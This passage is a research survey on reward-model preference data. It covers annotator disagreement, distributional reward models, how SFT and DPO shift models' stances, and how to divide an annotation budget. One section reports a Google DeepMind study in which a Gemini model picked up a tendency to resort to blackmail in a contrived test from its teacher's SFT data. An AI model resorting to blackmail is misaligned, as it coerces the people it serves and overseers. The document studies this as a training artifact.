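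The researchers then used the spread of predicted rewards to make scoring more cautious. They collected jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that divided rewards into categories did so 32.1% of the time when each response was scored by its average predicted reward. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its predicted range instead lowered the rate to 13.4%, because the range for helpful but harmful answers extended very low. With this scoring, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

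Like a tally, this formula can't show why a single pair split evenly, because equal means give 50% whatever the standard deviations are. The model can infer the spread only from other comparisons and assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

Zhang and colleagues improved on it by training on every vote and using each vote's strength. Their model predicts a tie if the difference in reward is below 0.5, a slight preference between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference above that. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts ties about 90% of the time, as in the sentence game. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, it predicts significant preferences about 62% of the time, split evenly between the two responses, as on the pet question. The two kinds of pair now produce different labels, so the model can learn to separate them.

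| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detecting contested pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detecting contested pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and spread, winner only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, with strengths and ties | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

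Adding strengths and ties restored accuracy to the ordinary model's level. Detection improved but remained weak. Even with the best score, 0.65, the detector would put a contested pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about a third of the time. It may still help find prompts that deserve human attention. The researchers used their rating model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and 21 of them involved a choice between complying and refusing.

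### Dropping, outvoting or modelling the minority

Dropping disputed pairs is simple and can produce a very good reward model. Wang and colleagues collected preference ratings from −3 to +3, usually from three to five people per pair. They kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where those ratings were more than two points apart, and then dropped the pairs with an average rating of zero. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Their best reward model came first among more than 140 on RewardBench.

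Some of that rise in agreement is automatic, since discarding the answers that differ most will always make the rest look more consistent. The rule also treats similar disputes very differently. If four annotators answer −3, −3, 3 and 3, it drops the pair. If five answer −3, −3, 2, 3 and 3, it keeps only the last three, and their average rounds to 3. A 60–40 split with firm views on both sides then enters the training data as "much better", the strongest label available. Even when a pair is dropped, the reward model will still score responses to similar prompts during reinforcement learning, based on what it learned from other pairs.

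Taking the majority vote keeps more of the data, and it works well when people share a preference but sometimes make mistakes. It also lets a developer train one model that behaves consistently. But a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when several views are valid, how a developer combines votes determines which of them the model can learn from.

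*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that majority labels make classifiers overconfident on the posts where people disagree. Its evidence comes from HateXplain, a dataset in which three people judge whether each post is hateful or merely offensive. The paper suggests that reward models have the same problem, but it did not test any. It also acknowledges that with three votes, one dissenter may have a different standard or may have misread the post.

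Modelling the groups lets the reward model predict each group's firm preference, which both other methods lose. This requires datasets that record who gave each label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers publish individual labels. HelpSteer2 first included only averages, but its individual labels were later released. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets that also describe the annotators and include prompts shared by several people, which makes conflicts between annotators easier to study. Some datasets may have enough labels per person to learn individual tastes, since MultiPref's annotators judged about 225 pairs each and HelpSteer2's about 75.

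For many style disputes, a developer may not need groups, because a user who wants a short answer can say so. The reward model then receives context that would otherwise be hidden. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models respond to such requests. It states a preference in the prompt and checks whether the matching response scores above three others. This doesn't settle what the model should do when the user states no preference, or when groups disagree about what anyone should be told.

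Some disagreement is error, so it would also be a mistake to model all of it as differences between groups. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% of MultiPref disagreements and 24% of HelpSteer2 ones. If two of five annotators notice a false claim and the other three miss it, the minority is right. A group model might treat the split as evidence that some people like false claims, and training on the majority label would reward the false claim. Checking the claim would fix the label, which neither method can do.

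Other votes may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that developers should find out whether a label reflects a stable preference, a weak one or none before deciding how to combine it with others. The way annotators read may offer some clues. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read each pair, and found that they agreed more when they re-read text and less when they took long, looping paths through it. Reading less of a response was not linked to more disagreement, so discarding votes from people who skimmed might remove few mistakes.

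## Do comparisons change a model's values at all?

Comparisons can change the stances a model takes on moral and political questions, but mainly when the two responses in a pair take different stances. Such pairs are rare in widely used preference datasets, so a model tends to keep most of the stances it had after SFT. The main evidence comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which tracked models' answers to value questions through SFT and then preference training.

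### Measuring a stance

Bhatia and colleagues started with prompts from PRISM and kept questions that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They excluded factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is. They used 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, climate change and the death penalty.

At regular points during training, the model answered each of the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives three numbers that sum to one, such as 0.3 for support, 0.6 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose. The "drift" is the change in one of these numbers over a stage of training. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. The neutral category includes both balanced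 answers and refusals, which complicates some of the results.

### SFT moves stances early

The researchers applied SFT to Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model.

On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral response by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral response but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. Both results match the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

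These datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. Bhatia and colleagues sorted 500 of WildChat's neutral examples and found that 62% were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 partly on human comparisons, so some of the apparent effect of SFT may come indirectly from those comparisons.

Some stances also predate SFT. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training documents and those of the resulting models on eight policy issues. The match already held for most models before SFT and persisted afterwards. For the open model OLMo 3, about 6.0% of the sampled documents in the main pretraining data leaned left or right, compared with 2.6% in the SFT data and 2.3% in the DPO data. SFT may therefore do more to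 determine whether a model expresses a stance than to create the stance.

### How small were the later shifts?

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on UltraFeedback and Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset. They used DPO, SimPO and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that relies on a separate reward model. They conclude that this training caused minimal or no drift, but their UltraFeedback results for three topics include some sizeable changes:

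| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes most of the abortion results, but not the climate change results, where SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, more than the 0.15 increase from SFT on Alpaca that the paper presents as evidence of SFT's influence.

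Every method also made the answers less neutral on every topic. A model trained on WildChat has learned to refuse many of these questions, and preference training may teach it to answer them. If most direct answers about climate action are supportive, support would rise even though no label ranked it above opposition. Measuring refusals and balanced answers separately would show how much of the drift comes from the model answering questions it used to refuse.

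### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to a small gap in values between the paired responses. They measured this gap as the distance between the two responses' sets of three stance probabilities. The distance is zero if both responses are equally neutral, and about 1.4 if one is entirely supportive and the other entirely opposed. In both datasets, it was very small for most pairs. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style.

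A preference label gives no information about features the two responses share. If both take the same stance, the label can't show which stance the annotator prefers, however much better one response is. The parts of a DPO step that would change the stance also largely cancel.

The value gap is therefore separate from the reward gap and from disagreement among annotators:

| Pair | Likely vote | Value gap |
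|---|---|---|
| Two answers about South Africa's president | Nearly unanimous | None |
| Two openings for the sentence game | Even, with weak preferences | None |
| A long and a short answer about gold and silver necklaces | Split, with firm preferences | None |
| An answer condemning racism and one defending it | Nearly unanimous | Wide |
| Two answers about physically disciplining a pet | Split, with firm preferences | Wide |

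Only the last two pairs can directly teach a model which side to take. Sorting pairs by reward gap, training loss or agreement would not separate these two from the others. Dropping contested pairs would remove the pet question but keep the racism question. The model could then learn values that nearly all annotators share, while its stances on disputed questions would depend mostly on SFT and pretraining.

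### What the labels can express

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined what seven preference datasets encode, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They distinguish "measurable" preferences, the ways a dataset's paired responses differ, from "expressed" preferences, the differences that predict the labels. For example, if both responses in every pair take a secular view, the labels can't show a preference between secular and traditional values.

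Movva and colleagues' method converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how the feature affects a response's chance of winning, controlling for length. Predictions based on these few features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. The method also found more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that summarises preference data as written principles.

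The way developers generate responses strongly affects which preferences a dataset can measure. For the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets, developers asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with "diverse values", and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice. A controversial topic is therefore not enough to make responses differ in values.

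The preferences expressed in different datasets also conflict. On LMArena, a site where users vote on answers from competing models, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the Helpful-Harmless dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Training on a mixture of the two could weaken both preferences or produce unexpected behaviour.

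Even when two responses differ in the values they express, comparing them may not teach a model the value it seems to. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise environmental advice in general, which few of the annotators may have intended.

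A small number of labels can have a large effect when the paired responses differ in a consistent way. Movva and colleagues found LMArena pairs in which users had preferred unsafe answers to refusals, and reversed the labels on 1,000 of them. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions from 8.9%, well below chance, to 46.2%. They did not test whether a language model trained with that reward model would become safer.

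### Training on opposite stances

To test whether wider value gaps produce larger shifts, Bhatia and colleagues collected 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and the Helpful-Harmless dataset. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote two responses to each prompt, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the resulting dataset always marked the supporting response as chosen, and the other always marked the opposing response as chosen.

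The table averages their results over the 11 topics. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance that the labels favoured.

| Starting model | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion, trained on WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion, trained on WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, trained on WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
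| Qwen3, 4 billion, trained on WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Model trained on Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Model trained on Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The DPO results show that comparisons can change a model's stances substantially. SimPO had a modest effect when the labels favoured support and almost none when they favoured opposition. PPO hardly moved the models trained on WildChat.

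The Alpaca results are uncertain because the paper gives identical drifts for a Llama model and a Qwen model, and one set is probably a copying error. If the figures are right for either model, PPO moved that model further towards opposition than DPO did. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's weak effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, but that can't be the whole explanation if PPO sometimes causes large shifts. The effect may also be weak because PPO can reward only answers the model itself writes, and a model that usually refuses rarely writes an opposing answer.

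Another problem with the comparison between methods is that DPO used a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. These were recommended settings for each method, but the higher rate may account for some of DPO's advantage. Running all three at several learning rates would help separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate.

Bhatia and colleagues also argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already holds but moves it only partway towards ones it rarely expresses. Their example is a Llama model on immigration, for which they report a figure of 0.46 for support when the labels favoured opposition. Their detailed results show that opposition rose by 0.46, while support fell by 0.06. On abortion, the same model's opposition rose by 0.90, so opposition must have become its dominant stance. The Qwen results fit their argument better, since that model moved about twice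 as far towards support as towards opposition.

### How strongly β restrains the change

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point, and they report an experiment that supports this. The usual reading of the formula implies the opposite. To reach an implicit gap of 3, the relative log-probabilities of the two responses must change by 30 if β is 0.1 but by only 3 if β is 1, so a smaller β should allow more drift once training has converged. A larger β also makes each update larger, which might speed up early training, but common optimisers rescale updates and remove much of this effect.

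Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide evidence for the usual reading in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They trained models on everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism. The labels always favoured the same side. The penalties below are the inverse of their β, to match the β used here. With reinforcement learning, Llama 3.1 chose the favoured side on 52% of new questions at a penalty of 0.2 and on 92% at a penalty of 0.001.

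They then reversed some labels at random to imitate disagreement. At the weakest penalty, when 25% of the labels favoured the minority side, the model chose the majority side 93% of the time, about as often as with unanimous labels. When 45% favoured the minority, it did so 70% of the time. Contested pairs can therefore move a model's values about as much as unanimous ones if one side has a clear majority.

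One-sided training can also make it harder for a model to adopt the other view on request. After DPO with a penalty of 0.05, GPT-4.1 mini followed instructions to answer from either side on fewer than 25% of questions, compared with more than 80% at a penalty of 2. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate this loss. After one-sided SFT, Llama 3.1 followed both instructions on only 0.9% of multiple-choice questions, down from 88%. But when it wrote its own answers, instructions to argue the opposing side still worked on average, though less well than before.

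Much of the loss was reversible. After Dierking and colleagues trained the same Llama model to recognise which answer matched each view, it again followed both instructions on 95% of questions, though it still chose the favoured side by default 90% of the time. A model's default stance can therefore change without the model losing its ability to represent other views.

### Balanced comparisons preserve an existing stance

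In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a dataset with equal numbers of labels for each side makes a model neutral with SFT but not with DPO. (This is a different team from the one that wrote the survey for statisticians.) The researchers first trained copies of Llama 3.1 on survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans, in mixtures ranging from all Democratic to all Republican. They then trained each copy again on a new mixture.

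A second round of SFT made every copy agree equally with both parties when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and moving a strongly partisan copy back to the middle required a clear majority of pairs favouring the other party.

The DPO formula predicts this. Ideal DPO training multiplies a model's starting odds of giving an answer by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of labels favouring that answer, so an even split leaves the odds unchanged. If a model starts out giving one party's answer 99% of the time, about 61% of the labels would have to favour the other party to make the odds even at the β of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used. SFT instead trains the model to match the proportions in the data, whatever its starting odds. Their SFT learning rate was also 40 times their DPO learning rate,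 which probably helped SFT overwrite the earlier preference.

On the pet-discipline question, an evenly divided group of annotators would therefore leave a DPO-trained model with whichever stance it had learned before.

### Evidence from Gemini

SFT also seems to matter most for the safety behaviour of some much larger models, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 research update. The team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had further training. The two versions scored very similarly on tests of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating on a coding task. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts.

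The researchers were surprised by this result and warn against applying it to other model families or future versions of Gemini. They attribute it to pretraining and SFT together, without separating their effects. One reader objected that Gemini's later safety training may be weak, and that stronger training could still change behaviour. The experiment also tested all the later training at once and measured safety rather than stances on disputed questions, so it is only indirect evidence about comparisons.

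In a follow-up that June, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reported that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the SFT data is often surprisingly ineffective at preventing it. The team studied two traits that Gemini 3 Flash could pick up from the teacher model that writes its SFT responses. One was doubting that the year was really 2026, and the other was resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

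They trained the pretrained Flash model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the responses were OLMo's original ones, which came from other models. They then replaced Gemini's responses with the original ones for only some of the prompts. Doing this for the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date removed the doubts about the date, and doing it for the 540 where a response involved role-play removed the blackmail. Deleting the same prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait.

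The researchers suggest that the model can still learn the trait from related behaviour in the remaining examples. Some of those examples may show a mild form of the trait, or the model may infer what kind of assistant would write the rest of the data. The replacement responses worked better because they showed the model what to do instead.

Liu and colleagues found that political and religious stances can spread in a similar way. They had partisan teacher models answer questions from WinoGrande, GSM8K and a general-knowledge test, then trained smaller student models on the answers. None of the questions called for an opinion, but the students moved towards their teachers' views in every combination tested, even when the two came from different model families. A student may therefore pick up its teacher's political stances even if political examples are removed from the SFT data. The same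 might happen with a preference dataset whose responses come from such a teacher, but neither team tested that.

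## How should a fixed annotation budget be divided?

A developer who can pay for 10,000 labels can buy one label for each of 10,000 pairs or several labels for each of fewer pairs. For general helpfulness, the evidence mostly favours many pairs with one label each. Repeated labels are worth paying for when the developer needs to know whether people disagree, and why.

### Three ways to spend 10,000 labels

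Suppose the pairs come in equal numbers from three groups, in which 55%, 73% and 95% of annotators prefer the better response. These shares match reward gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3. A label counts as right here if it agrees with most annotators.

| True split | One label is right | Majority of five is right | Three annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 55% | 59% | 26% |
| 73–27 | 73% | 87% | 41% |
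| 95–5 | 95% | 99.9% | 86% |

The developer could label 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. A third plan starts by using 7,500 labels to label 2,500 pairs three times each. About 1,230 of those pairs split 2–1, and collecting two more labels for each uses nearly all of the remaining 2,500 labels.

| Plan | Pairs | Share of labels that are right | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 10,000 | 74% | 7,430 | 2,570 |
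| Five labels each | 2,000 | 82% | 1,640 | 360 |
| Three each, then two more if split | 2,500 | 82% | 2,060 | 440 |

If only the majority matters, the third plan beats the second. Three matching votes are already a majority of five, so two more could not change the result. The developer gets the same accuracy and 25% more pairs, but learns less about the size of each majority, since some 3–0 votes would have ended 3–2.

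Single labels produce far more mistakes than repeated labels, but 1,500 of the 2,570 mistakes fall on the 55–45 pairs, where picking the worse response loses little reward. Mistakes also partly cancel across similar pairs when a reward model learns shared features, and labeling new pairs instead of repeating old ones covers more kinds of difference between responses. In theory, single labels therefore train the better reward model if annotators' mistakes are independent. Neither method fixes a bias that all the annotators share.

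Majority labels also exaggerate preferences. If 73% of people prefer a response, a majority of five annotators prefers it 87% of the time, and a reward model trained on those majorities would learn a reward gap of 1.9 instead of 1. Training on all five votes avoids this.

### What a unanimity rule removes

Some developers might keep only the pairs on which the first three annotators agree. In the example, that leaves about 1,270 of 2,500 pairs, and the share of 55–45 pairs falls from 33% to 17%. When three annotators agree on a 55–45 pair, they choose the less popular response 35% of the time.

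Requiring five matching votes would cut the share of near-ties to about 7%, but it would also discard 23% of the clear-cut pairs. The budget is too small to keep adding votes until every near-tie has a reliable winner, since a pair with a gap of 0.2 needs about 270 labels.

### Telling a near-tie from a contested pair

The sentence game and the pet-discipline question would each produce a 3–2 vote 62.5% of the time, so the five-label plan can't distinguish them. Pooling votes from other pairs doesn't help by itself. Saravanan and colleagues extended their impossibility result to any finite set of questions. If two explanations predict the same vote shares on every question, they predict the same dataset.

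Strong assumptions can sometimes make up for not knowing who gave each label. In a small example, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) separated two annotators with opposite preferences by using a model that matched how the labels were produced. The same approach failed at a larger scale. A developer would usually do better to ask annotators for more information.

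The most direct way to tell contested pairs from near-ties is to ask the same annotators again, since indifferent people repeat their choice about half the time and people with firm views about 90% of the time. Suppose five annotators each judge a pair twice, and the developer calls it contested if at least four repeat their choice. This rule would correctly label 93% of contested pairs and mislabel 19% of near-ties as contested.

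Real preferences may be less stable than that. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days, they chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called a response "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". If contested preferences repeat only 74% of the time, the rule identifies 61% of contested pairs. Repeats are therefore more useful for describing a group of similar pairs than for classifying a single pair.

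Repeating a label costs as much as collecting a new one, and the same annotator has to return. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for sessions of about 30 minutes, and the study kept roughly nine judgments from each. That comes to about 74 cents a judgment, including pay for the time spent assembling a personal profile. At that price, five repeats on each of 100 split pairs would cost $370 and use 5% of the 10,000 labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also suggests repeating a small subset, but doesn't specify how much repetition a developer needs.

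Removing annotators who answer repeats inconsistently can change the majority verdict as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings that the same paper analysed, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen for inconsistency when recruiting.

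Asking for the strength of a preference is much cheaper, because the annotator has already read both responses and needs only a finer scale. Ratings of −3, −3, 3 and 3 suggest a contested pair, while ratings of −1, −1, 1 and 1 suggest a near-tie. But people use scales differently, and about a quarter of the "much better" choices above weren't repeated three days later.

The strength ratings also help only if the developer keeps them all. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), like its predecessor, kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair, which can discard the ratings of a second group of annotators who disagreed with the first.

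Repeat labels and strength ratings don't show when annotators are answering different questions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can be firm and consistent, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out. The remedy is clearer instructions, not a model of two groups. Asking annotators for reasons can expose these different readings. At $14 an hour and a minute per reason, each would cost about 23 cents, so reasons for 500 labels would add $117, plus the time to read and classify them. People may also invent a reason afterwards, a real worry because annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their choices.

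### More pairs or more annotators?

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google (2025) studied this trade-off for evaluation, where people's ratings are the standard for comparing two models. They simulated comparisons in which one model was deliberately made worse, varying the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. The table gives the smallest budget at which the difference was statistically significant, and the number of raters per item that showed it most clearly.

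| Ratings modelled on | Matching the majority vote: budget | Raters per item | Matching the full spread of votes: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Extra raters per item add little when the aim is to match the majority. In the simulation with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model scored strictly higher on majority-vote accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, but in only 41% with 100 raters for each of 25 items. Having many raters per item works better for matching the whole range of opinion.

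Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, turned these results into a framework and released the simulator. They recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority, and more raters, often over ten, for capturing the range of opinion. They estimate that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided to suit the measure. They warn that the usual one to five raters are often too few, but the table shows this is mainly a problem when measuring the range of opinion.

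The exact number is uncertain even there. When Pandita and colleagues optimized for the narrowest confidence intervals instead of the most significant difference, the best number of raters for the full spread was five to seven on these three datasets. They have not checked their simulations against new ratings collected according to their plan. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows how much such estimates depend on the method, since resampling the data differently raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500.

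These numbers don't apply to training. An evaluation compares a model with each item's ratings, so it needs a good estimate of them, whereas training can combine labels from thousands of similar pairs without a precise estimate for any one pair. The distinction between the two aims probably does apply, so a developer who wants the model to follow the majority should buy more pairs, while one who wants it to represent the range of opinion needs several people's views on the same questions.

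Evidence from related tasks also favours spreading labels over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how panels of annotators would label emotions in conversation. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant at 14. The first extra label on an item improved predictions, but the second helped only a third to two fifths as much.

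If a developer wants several labels per pair, *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) supports adding them only to pairs where the vote is still unsettled. The paper used 20 or 21 real labels per item to simulate different ways of recruiting annotators to judge whether two passages from news interviews were paraphrases. Stopping once enough annotators agreed balanced cost and accuracy better than using a fixed number of annotators per item. The chosen rule used about 6.8 annotators per item on average.

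None of these experiments trained a language model on preferences. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) noted that few studies had compared adding annotators with adding training examples, even for models built to predict individual annotators. The closest preference result is Kaufmann and colleagues' reward model, which needed 30% fewer pairs, but that saving would not cover the cost of three additional labels on each pair.

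### Which pairs should people label?

An AI judge can label most pairs cheaply while people label the doubtful ones. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on the results. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores supported GPT-4o's label. They automatically flipped the labels at the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model scored the other response much higher, and had people label the next most doubtful pairs. They retrained the reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels its scores supported most strongly, then repeated the cycle.

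On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, this approach used human labels for about 9,700 of the 161,000 pairs (6%), which is close to the budget in the example. The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on each set of labels beat its SFT version.

| Source of labels | Helpful-Harmless | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
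| GPT-4o, plus people on a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting clearly beat random selection, but the "human" labels were unusually clean. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels it contradicted, 25% for Helpful-Harmless and 20% for the summaries. They used the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment. This probably changed near-ties and contested pairs most. With the original labels, full human labelling gave only 51.0% and 59.4%. Real annotators would produce labels like the originals, so a developer should not count on 6% being enough.

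How people label may matter as much as which pairs they see. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how different ways of checking preference data affected a reward model's average benchmark score. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score 0.9 points above the result for AI judges alone.

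In a separate test, the same annotators worked under three sets of conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding a description of the task and guidelines for that pair raised it by 1.1. When they also had to check facts with a search engine and have code run, the gain was 3.2. The paper doesn't report how long each label took, but even if careful checking tripled the cost per label, collecting a third as many careful labels might be a better use of the budget.

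A developer can decide how many pairs people should review by measuring how often the AI judge is wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends setting the human budget at the measured error rate plus a buffer. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in final performance on four of its six datasets. If an AI judge erred on 25% of pairs and the developer could find exactly those errors, 10,000 human labels would cover 40,000 pairs. The developer could estimate that error rate to within about four percentage points from a random sample of 500 human labels.

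However, "error" has no clear meaning on a contested pair. An AI judge might confidently condemn all physical discipline of pets. The pair would then never reach a person, and the view held by half the annotators would disappear from the data. A random audit protects against this better than one limited to doubtful pairs. A stronger judge would not necessarily help. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending a reward model's uncertain cases to a more capable AI, which suits pairs with a checkable answer but cannot reveal how people divide.

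### Experts or crowds?

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared expert annotators, who were highly educated and had received several rounds of training, with an external group. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a tie. They gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and opposite answers on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, only one group called a tie, so they mostly disagreed about whether a difference mattered. The experts matched GPT-4's labels 64% of the time and the external group 44%, although agreeing with GPT-4 doesn't prove that the experts were right.

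Experts are worth more when there is a correct answer that other people tend to miss. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and costs as much as three crowd workers who are each right 73% of the time. The majority of the three would be right 82% of the time, or less often if they share a misconception. On the pet-discipline question, an expert could correct a false claim about animal behaviour, but their view on what is acceptable would count the same as any other annotator's.

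### A rule for each aim

For general helpfulness, a developer with a budget of 10,000 human labels could first have an AI judge label a large pool of pairs. The developer could then spend 500 human labels on a random audit, 9,000 on pairs the judge probably got wrong, and 500 on repeat labels. Each of the 9,000 would go to a different pair, in at least two batches. Experiments support targeting likely errors, and experiments on related tasks support spreading labels across many items. Xu and colleagues also found that several rounds of labelling beat a single round by up to 4.2 points. The exact split is an inference, as is the assumption that one label per pair works best for preference training.

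When annotators apply a narrow written policy, the budget is better spent on fewer, more careful labels. Two trained annotators could check each pair against the policy, with a third deciding if they disagree. If each is right 95% of the time, this takes about 2.1 labels per pair and produces a correct majority 99% of the time. The budget would cover about 4,770 pairs, or 1,600 if careful labels cost three times as much. The case for this design rests on that arithmetic. The Skywork experiment and Google's ad-safety study support careful, expert labelling, though neither isolates the effect of expertise. Disagreements could also be used to rewrite unclear parts of the policy, which is a reasonable inference from the fact that people read criteria differently.

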